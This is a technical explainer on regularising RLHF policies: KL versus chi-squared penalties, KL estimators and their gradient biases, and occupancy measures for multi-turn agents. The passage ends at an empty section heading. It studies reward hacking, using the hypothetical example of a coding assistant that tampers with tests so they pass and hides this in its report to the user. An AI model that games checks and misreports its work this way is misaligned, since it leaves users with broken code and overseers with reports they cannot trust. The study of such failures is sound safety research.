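# Regularising RLHF policies: action distributions and occupancy measures in single-turn and multi-turn training

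## Fine-tuning a language model while keeping it near a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its output. Developers take a model that already gives usable answers, train a second model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. They usually add a penalty, known generally as regularisation, that grows as the model moves away from where it started. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, is used to measure this change.

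The penalty needs a measure of how far apart two models are. One option is to give both models the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to what comes next. Another is to run each model and compare which texts, files or conversations it produces, and how often. The two measurements agree for a model that writes one answer and stops, but they can differ for a model that uses tools over many turns. The choice between them may then determine how well the penalty guards against training that exploits errors in the ratings.

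### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe as instruction tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning or one of several alternatives to it. In instruction tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and train a pretrained model to imitate them. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model normally becomes the reference model in the later stages.

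Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The number is higher for the kind of answer that people preferred.

Reinforcement learning then runs as a loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the language model writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The training program subtracts the penalty from this score. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of responses that scored well and lowers that of the rest.

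The reward model's score is only a proxy for the true reward, meaning whatever the designer would really value in an answer, which nobody can write down as a formula. The proxy is most reliable on text like its training examples, which mostly resemble the supervised model's answers. Nothing in the learning algorithm keeps the language model close to such text. The algorithm moves probability towards the highest-scoring responses, which tend to include some that the reward model overrates, so hard optimisation selects for the reward model's mistakes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe this as overoptimisation, in which the language model overfits to inaccuracies in the reward model and its quality degrades as training goes on.

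Without a regularisation penalty, the model can drift into nonsensical text that the proxy reward still scores highly. In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran RLHF with no penalty and found that the true reward fell from 16.37 for the starting model to 9.16. The true reward in this experiment was a scoring function kept out of training, because the experiment needed one that a computer could evaluate.

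This failure is more broadly called reward hacking, and it predates language models. Laidlaw's conference talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opens with a popular example, a boat in a racing game that never finishes its laps because it can collect points by repeatedly crashing into a wall. Such cases are easy to recognise but hard to define. Optimising a reward unrelated to the designer's aims would also give poor results, but few people would call that hacking. It is also unclear how poor the results must be, since no proxy leads to exactly the best behaviour. Laidlaw addresses both problems by defining reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must track the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

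Reward hacking still occurs when the reward model is replaced by a program that checks whether answers are right. In *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) treat it as common both in RLHF and in training on these verifiable rewards. They write that most earlier work limits it with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model.

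### A coding assistant as a decision problem

Suppose a coding assistant's user has a repository with one failing test and wants working code. The training score measures whether the test passes. This is a reasonable proxy for working code until the assistant deletes the test or edits it to pass regardless of what the code does.

The assistant might do this job in a single message, replying with a corrected function after the user pastes in the original and the error. Or it might have tools that let it search the repository, open and edit files, and run the tests. In that case, it sees the output of each command before choosing the next one.

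Both versions are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At step $t$, the assistant takes an action $a_t$ based on the current state $s_t$ and receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. The environment, here the computer that holds the repository, then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model, and the reference policy is the reference model. An episode is one run, from the user's request to the end of the work.

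Training aims at a high return, which adds up the rewards of an episode and gives later ones less weight. Laidlaw and colleagues use the normalised form

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes that the policy generates. A reward at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. If the assistant's only reward arrives at step 20, it keeps 82% of its weight when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 12% when $\gamma = 0.9$. The $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the return between 0 and 1 whenever the individual rewards lie in that range.

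A single late reward is typical. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), which deals with tool-calling and coding agents, assigns one reward at the end of the episode for completing the task. This makes it hard to tell which action led to success or failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 50-step run that fails, where a score for the whole run does not identify the step that caused the failure.

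An action can be a token (a word or piece of a word), a whole response, or a whole turn in a longer session, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the whole-response view is compatible with the token view, because the rewards and penalties of a response can be spread over its tokens. When a model uses tools, some of the text in an action may not affect the environment. In *SAPO* (2026), a method for training agents over several turns, each action contains reasoning followed by a command, and only the command reaches the environment. Two models can therefore write very different text on a turn and still have the same effect on the environment.

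We also have to decide what counts as the state, because an agent can rarely observe its whole environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a text game in which the agent enters "go south" and gets back a line about standing in front of a garden, while the rest of the game world stays hidden. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. The coding assistant's problem is also partially observable, since it sees the output of its commands but not everything on the disk.

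One remedy is to define the state as everything the assistant has written and received so far. This full-history state suits language models, whose next output depends on the preceding text. Alternatively, the state can be the contents of the repository. This is a merged state, because many histories can lead to it. For example, if two sessions fix the same two files in opposite orders and finish with identical code, they end in the same merged state but in different full-history states.

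### The one-step case

If the assistant answers in a single message, most of this machinery drops away. There is one state (the prompt), one action (the response) and one reward, after which the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" of the casino, with the prompt as the context. Its return is simply

$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_0,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s, a)\right],$$

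where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of prompts in the dataset.

Papers formalise single-turn fine-tuning in different ways. Laidlaw and colleagues treat it as an MDP with a discount factor of 0, so nothing after the first step counts. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes preference-based fine-tuning as a degenerate MDP with a horizon of one step and a discount factor of 1, and contrasts it with the partially observable, many-step problem that agents face. Both discount factors give the same objective, because only the first reward counts and it is not discounted.

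The important feature of the bandit for regularisation is that the policy doesn't influence the state, because prompts come from the dataset regardless of how the model responds. But once the assistant has tools, its earlier commands help determine what it responds to next.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A divergence is a number that says how different two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. Two divergences matter here, and both start from the ratio between the probability $P(x)$ that the trained policy gives an outcome and the probability $Q(x)$ that the reference policy gives it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, and the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

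$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\!\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right], \qquad \chi^2(P \parallel Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right] - 1.$$

Both averages are over outcomes of the trained policy. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats.

Suppose that when a test fails, the coding assistant can edit either the code or the test. The reference policy edits the code 90% of the time and the test 10% of the time, and training has reversed these proportions.

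| Outcome | Reference | Trained | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.111 | −2.197 |
| Edit the test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.197 |

Weighting each row by the trained policy's probabilities gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.1 \times (-2.197) + 0.9 \times 2.197 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats},$$

$$\chi^2 = 0.1 \times 0.111 + 0.9 \times 9 - 1 \approx 7.11.$$

The KL and chi-squared values are on different scales, so it means little that one is larger, but they also grow at different rates. If the reference policy had edited the test only 1% of the time, with the trained policy still at 90%, the ratio for that outcome would be 90 instead of 9. KL would roughly double, to 3.82 nats, while chi-squared would rise more than elevenfold, to about 80. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much harsher than a KL penalty on behaviour that was very rare under the reference policy and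 has become common.

### Actions, or the situations they bring about

These formulas can be used to compare any two distributions, so we still have to decide which distributions a penalty should compare. The example compared action distributions, which describe what each policy would do after finding a failing test. But when the assistant uses tools, its situation at turn 30 depends on its actions in the previous 29 turns.

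Suppose the reference policy tampers with a test on one turn in a thousand, and training raises this to one turn in fifty. The two policies still behave almost alike on any single turn. But over a session of fifty turns, the chance of at least one tampered test rises from about 5% to about 64%, and after that the assistant is working in a repository whose tests are no longer reliable. Conversely, a trained policy may differ from the reference policy on every turn, by searching more before it edits or writing longer explanations, yet produce the same working code.

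Laidlaw and colleagues make this argument with a self-driving car on a cliff road. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn hardly changes the car's action distribution, but it greatly increases how often the car is at the bottom of the cliff. They propose that the penalty should compare occupancy measures, which record the share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair. The first version of *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, a 2023 workshop paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, introduced the idea and tested it in a small gridworld and in autonomous vehicle control.

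Laidlaw and colleagues' longer 2024 paper addressed RLHF, which looked like a counterexample because penalties on action distributions had worked well for language models. They argued that in RLHF as developers then practised it, penalising action distributions is equivalent to penalising occupancy measures, so developers were already regularising occupancy measures without intending to. They said this equivalence depends on strict assumptions that hold almost nowhere else. In the version presented at ICLR 2025, they expected the two penalties to diverge in the near future, as developers began to train models on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

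In his talk, Laidlaw recommends two separate changes together, replacing KL with chi-squared and replacing action distributions with occupancy measures. For an assistant that replies in one message, only the change of divergence can make a difference, because the occupancy measure contains no information beyond what is in the action distributions. The case for occupancy measures therefore has to rest on assistants that use tools.

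## How the KL penalty is defined and computed

Most RLHF objectives penalise the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy over whole responses. This divergence cannot be computed exactly for a language model, so training programs estimate it from sampled responses. Several common ways of turning the estimate into a parameter update apply a different penalty from the one in the objective, and one applies no penalty.

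### From whole responses to single tokens

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_0}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the policy that maximises this objective as $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, this policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, so a small coefficient allows very large changes.

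A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio of a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is therefore a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The KL divergence is the average of this sum over the trained policy's responses. At each position we can first hold the prefix $y_{<t}$ (the tokens so far) fixed and average over the next token. That inner average is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

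$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The sequence-level KL equals the expected sum of token-level KLs over prefixes that the trained policy generates. It can rise because the trained and reference policies differ more at some prefix, or because the trained policy more often reaches prefixes where they already differed. This dependence on how often the policy reaches each prefix connects the formula to occupancy measures in single-turn training.

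The exact KL penalty is infeasible to compute because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A program could still sum over the whole vocabulary at a single prefix. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that doing this at every step takes a lot of memory, which is why earlier work used only the sampled token.

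### Three estimators

The usual formulas for a sampled token go back to a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Writing $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The simplest estimator, $k_1$, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. Schulman had been using $k_2$ in code because it varies less from sample to sample, though its average is slightly wrong. The third, $k_3$, adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$, where $r$ is the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. Under the trained policy, $r$ has a mean of 1 as long as that policy gives some probability to every token the reference policy might write, so $k_3$ has the correct average. It is also never negative.

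Suppose the coding assistant writes a three-token response, and the two policies gave its tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Reference | Trained | $r$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Whole response | 0.04 | 0.06 | | 0.405 | 0.844 | 0.739 |

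The $k_1$ total is $\log(0.06/0.04)$, the log-ratio of the whole response. The other two totals are quite different. None of the three is the KL divergence, which is an average over all the responses the assistant might have written.

We can work out that average by hand for the failing-test example, in which training raised test edits from 10% to 90% and the KL divergence was 1.76 nats. When the assistant edits the test, $k_1$ is 2.20 and $k_3$ is 1.31. When it edits the code, $k_1$ is −2.20 and $k_3$ is 5.80. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, both average 1.76, which matches the KL divergence. But $k_2$ is 2.41 in either case, so its average is higher than the KL divergence.

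The usual complaint about $k_1$ is that it can be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes its high variance as notorious, and even the average over a batch can be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. AlpacaFarm, an early RLHF codebase, clamped the estimate at zero, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* notes. In the failing-test example, clamping would raise the average from 1.76 to 1.98.

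The advantage of $k_3$ depends on the policies being close. If the trained policy edited the test only 20% of the time, the variance of $k_3$ would be about a nineteenth of that of $k_1$. At 90%, it is slightly larger than that of $k_1$. The estimate is also unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being scored, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. This condition is easy to miss in large training runs, where the responses often come from a slightly older copy of the model.

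### In the reward or in the loss

A training program can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the first case, it computes the estimate for each response, treats it as a constant, and subtracts $\beta$ times the estimate from the score. In the second, it adds the estimator's formula to the loss and differentiates it with respect to the model's parameters. Early RLHF work put $k_1$ in the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group, popularised using $k_3$ in the loss.

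These are not two routes to the same update. The average of an estimator $\hat{K}$ depends on the parameters twice, once through the formula for $\hat{K}$ and once through the responses that the policy writes. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat{K}] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \hat{K}] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat{K}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the response $y$ more likely. Automatic differentiation doesn't account for the parameters' effect on the sampling, so a penalty in the loss produces only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \hat{K}]$, while a penalty in the reward produces only the other term.

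For $k_1$ in the loss, the result is zero. The reference policy's probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so $\nabla k_1$ is just $\nabla \log \pi$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

This penalty therefore adds noise to the update but has no effect on average. Since one of the two terms is zero for $k_1$, the other is the whole gradient, so using $k_1$ in the reward gives an unbiased gradient estimate.

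An online note by Liu shows that each version amounts to multiplying $\nabla \log \pi$ by some coefficient, which makes the versions easy to compare in the failing-test example. A positive coefficient makes an action less likely after the assistant takes it, and a negative one makes it more likely. The last column gives the average rate at which the penalty appears to rise as the log-odds of editing the test increase. The correct value is 0.40.

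| Version | Coefficient | Edit the test | Edit the code | Expected slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | $-\log r$ | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0.40 |
| $k_1$ in loss | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in loss | $-\log r$ | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0.40 |
| $k_3$ in loss | $1 - r$ | 0.89 | −8 | 0.80 |
| $k_3$ in reward | $r - 1 - \log r$ | 1.31 | 5.80 | −0.40 |

Using $k_3$ in the reward is the worst of these. It penalises the assistant by 5.80 for editing the code, which the reference policy prefers, and by only 1.31 for editing the test, so it drives the policy further from the reference. $k_2$ gives a biased value but the right gradient for a single token.

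The 0.80 for $k_3$ in the loss is the slope of a different divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \parallel \pi)$. Many papers call this the forward KL and the intended penalty the reverse KL. Tang and Munos show that training with $k_3$ in the loss converges to the policy that best trades off reward against the forward KL. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy is then correct 99.96% of the time under the intended penalty, but 91% of the time under the forward KL.

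The mistake matters less when training stays near the reference policy, because the two divergences are nearly equal there. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.001$ and found that using $k_3$ in the loss gave similar rewards to using the correct gradient at a given KL divergence.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison so far. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used a program to check the answers. They tried $k_1$ and $k_3$ in each position, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1, always updating on fresh responses from the current policy.

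With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at every coefficient but one, and for Qwen at some of them. In the stable runs, Qwen performed about as well as it did with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. Training was stable with the other two versions, and $k_1$ in the reward performed better than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% outside the training domain.

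Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores both terms of the product rule. These versions again outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone, even when the estimator was $k_3$. This is good evidence that the biased gradient causes the worse performance. The researchers could not say why the unbiased versions end up more accurate. They checked the model's entropy and its forward KL from the reference policy, but neither explained the gap.

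Larger coefficients lowered accuracy even when the penalty was correct, and in a code-reasoning task the run with no penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the responses came from older copies of the model, as they do in asynchronous training. In that setting, using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. All these experiments used verifiable rewards and measured accuracy, so we can learn from them how to apply a KL penalty but little about whether it prevents reward hacking.

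Other work suggests $k_2$ as a fix. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that do not generate text strictly left to right. It reports uncontrolled drift with $k_1$ in the loss and gradient spikes with $k_3$, and favours $k_2$ because its gradient is unbiased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) defines a hybrid with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$. The hybrid's gradient also becomes biased once the responses come from an older policy, though usually less so than the alternatives.

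### The part of the gradient that token losses leave out

So far the gradient has been that of a single choice. In a long response each token also determines the prefixes that follow. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$, which is its $k_1$ value. Tang and Munos split the gradient of the summed KL as follows:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \ell_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]}_{\text{fixed prefixes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \Big(\sum_{s > t} \ell_s\Big) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]}_{\text{changed prefixes}}.$$

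The fixed-prefix part changes the next-token probabilities at the prefixes the policy already reaches. The changed-prefix part makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to prefixes where the policies' next-token probabilities differ.

Suppose the coding assistant first edits either the code or the test, then writes a message to the user. Both policies edit the test 10% of the time. They write the same messages after editing the code, but after editing the test, the KL divergence between their message distributions is 3 nats because the trained policy has learned to hide what it did. The total KL is $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ nats.

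The fixed-prefix part acts only on the message, since the two policies agree on what to edit. The changed-prefix part adds a slope of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 0.27$ with respect to the log-odds of editing the test. A training program that follows the full gradient therefore discourages test edits as well as misleading messages. A program that drops the changed-prefix part treats the tampered repository as given, as if the assistant had not caused it.

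Implementations often drop this part. If a loss sums separate penalties for each token, its gradient contains at most the fixed-prefix part, even if the loss uses $k_2$ and each token's gradient is correct. Tang and Munos find this design in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in the published pseudocode of GRPO. With $k_3$, as in GRPO, the loss gives the gradient of a forward KL at each token, over prefixes from the trained policy. This differs from even the fixed-prefix part of the intended gradient, and it does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

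By contrast, $k_1$ in the reward keeps both parts if the program credits each token with the penalties on all later tokens. Programs already handle later rewards this way, so the penalty needs no special treatment. Penalising each token only for its own log-ratio would lose the changed-prefix part here too.

The report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an open-weight model, describes a partial correction that multiplies each token's $k_3$ by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that generated the response. Differentiating this product supplies the term missing when $k_3$ alone is in the loss, so the slope in the failing-test example would be the correct 0.40. The report calls the resulting gradient unbiased and credits it with more stable training. The gradient is unbiased for the KL at each token, but it still omits the changed-prefix part because the ratio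 covers only one token at a time.

The practical effect is less clear. Tang and Munos tested it by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the only objective. Token-level $k_3$ made little progress. The correct token-level gradient brought the KL down, and the full gradient brought it down faster, especially with variance reduction. Variance reduction matters because an early token's coefficient sums the log-ratios of all later tokens, so it becomes noisier as responses get longer. The two models in this experiment began far apart, whereas a typical RLHF run begins with the policy and reference identical, so the choice of gradient probably matters less there. Neither this experiment nor those in *A Comedy of Estimators* involved tool use, where an early action can change much more about what follows.

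### Adding up tokens or averaging them

The chain rule gives a sum over tokens, but many programs take an average. If the policies differ by 0.01 nats at every token, the sum is 1 nat for a 100-token response and 100 nats for a 10,000-token one, while the average is 0.01 nats for both. Only the summed penalty therefore discourages long responses. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that work on reasoning models often moved the penalty from the reward to the loss for this reason, since these models need room to write long responses.

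Averaging the KL penalty over tokens has the same effect as summing it with a smaller coefficient only if the program doesn't also average the reward. For example, subtracting $\beta$ times the average KL from the score of a 1,000-token response is the same as subtracting $\beta/1000$ times the sum. GRPO's standard loss divides both the reward term and the penalty of each token by the length of the response, so the balance between them within a response stays the same, but each token of a long response has less weight than a token of a short one.

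Programs also differ in how they average over a batch. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an average KL of 0.02 nats and another has 900 tokens with an average of 0.10. GRPO averages within each response first, which would give 0.06. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gives every token in the batch equal weight in its loss, and a KL penalty averaged that way would be 0.092. Summing the KL over each response and then averaging the two sums gives 46 nats. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, credits the work on Dr. GRPO, another variant, with finding and removing a bias towards longer responses. We can't compare coefficients or KL values from different papers until we know which convention each paper uses.

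### A fixed reference or the previous policy

Papers also use KL divergence, or something close to it, to limit how far the policy moves in a single update. This limit, called a trust region, is separate from the reference penalty, even when one algorithm contains both. Training typically generates a large batch of responses and then makes several updates with it. By the last update, the policy differs from the old policy that generated the responses, so they are a less reliable guide.

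Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, describe the standard ways to keep the new policy close to the old one. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) imposes a hard limit on the KL divergence from the old policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and GRPO use clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old token probabilities outside a narrow band around 1.

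A trust region limits the size of each step, but not how far the policy can move from the starting model over many steps, because the old policy is replaced with each new batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026), which replaces clipping with an explicit target, illustrates this. For a group of sampled responses with old probabilities $p_i^{\mathrm{old}}$ and standardised scores $u_i$, the target is proportional to $p_i^{\mathrm{old}} e^{u_i/\eta}$. This has the same form as the best policy under a reference penalty, with the old policy in place of the reference and $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. But the next step starts from the new policy. If the scores stayed the same, ten steps would have the same effect as one step with a tenth of the original $\eta$, and the starting model's influence would keep shrinking with further steps.

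Training can also lack a trust region unintentionally. If a program makes only one update per batch, the current and old policies are identical, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never takes effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on an arithmetic game. GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, moving far from the reference policy, and a small KL penalty did not prevent it. A strong enough KL penalty did prevent collapse with another algorithm that had no clipping. A strong enough reference penalty can therefore partly replace a trust region, but clipping cannot replace a reference penalty.

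Some recipes reset the reference policy during training, which blurs the difference. In the *ARMOR* experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model until just before its validation score began to fall. They then used that checkpoint as the reference policy and continued training with different KL coefficients. Coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it by stopping further improvement. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate rapidly. The results were similar for $k_2$ and $k_3$, so the bias of $k_3$ probably did not cause the decline. However, the experiments used penalties in the loss and did not test the full sequence-level gradient.

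### What recent training recipes do

DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that did much to popularise reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, kept the GRPO penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, the optimal policy under the exact objective would multiply the odds of a right answer by $e^{1000}$. The penalty is clearly weak, although training stops long before the policy reaches that point.

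*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the corrected $k_3$ penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy and varies its strength by domain, with little or none for mathematics. To guard against outdated data, it also ignores a badly scored response if the current policy's KL divergence from the old policy that generated it is too large.

Many other recipes omit the reference penalty. DAPO removed it in 2025 to let the model explore further and to save memory. Zhang and colleagues omit it by default because, they argue, complex reasoning often requires moving far from the starting model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained without it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason between tool calls, includes a $k_3$ penalty in its loss but sets the coefficient to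 zero. It says that clipping prevents the policy from moving too far from the reference policy, but the ratio in its formula compares the current policy with itself.

Removing the penalty can hurt performance even when the reward is exact. Kaddour trained small transformers to reverse a sequence, rewarding them only if the whole output was right. On sequences of seven tokens, GRPO's error rate was 14.5% with its KL penalty and 66.6% without it. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but agent training also typically gives a single reward at the end.

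Developers who keep the penalty can often get the correct version through configuration settings. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward for three widely used libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. In OpenRLHF, this means leaving the KL loss option off. If a paper reports only "a KL penalty" and a coefficient, readers can't tell which divergence the model was trained on or whether the model was penalised for the situations it brought about.

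## Occupancy measures and why they coincide with action penalties in single-turn training

To penalise a model for the situations it brings about, we need a probability distribution over those situations, called the occupancy measure. In single-turn training, the KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures equals the KL divergence between their responses, which RLHF already penalises. In other settings the two penalties can differ, but the discount factor limits how much.

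### The share of time a policy spends in each state

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, the version of their work presented at ICLR 2025, define the state-action occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots\right].$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. A visit at step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total over all state-action pairs equal to 1. The state occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s)$ counts visits to a state regardless of the action, so $\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)$.

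The occupancy measure is also the probability that each state-action pair is the last one in a session that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. Moulin and Neu (2023) rely on this to collect data in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*. Their algorithm returns to a starting state with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, so the pairs it records between resets follow the policy's occupancy measure.

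Take the coding assistant that tampers with a test on one turn in a thousand before training and on one turn in fifty afterwards. Suppose the state records only whether the tests are intact or tampered with. Tampering is permanent, and both policies behave identically after it. If a policy tampers with probability $p$ on each turn, the tests are still intact at step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^t$, so

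$$\mu_\pi(\text{intact}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-p)^t = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, the occupancy measures are:

| State and action | Reference | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tests intact, edit the code | 0.952 | 0.495 |
| Tests intact, edit the test | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Tests tampered with, any action | 0.047 | 0.495 |

On any turn with intact tests, the trained and reference policies' chances of tampering differ by only 1.9 percentage points. But the trained policy spends half of its discounted time in a repository with unreliable tests, compared with 5% for the reference policy.

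The occupancy measure contains everything about a policy that affects its return. If we substitute the definition of the return and collect the terms for each state-action pair, we get

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\left[R(s,a)\right].$$

If the true reward is 1 on every turn with intact tests and 0 otherwise, the return falls from 0.953 to 0.505. The formula holds for every reward function, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under all of them, including the true reward that nobody can write down. It is therefore natural to penalise differences in occupancy measure when the proxy reward may be wrong.

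### Two ways to penalise a change of policy

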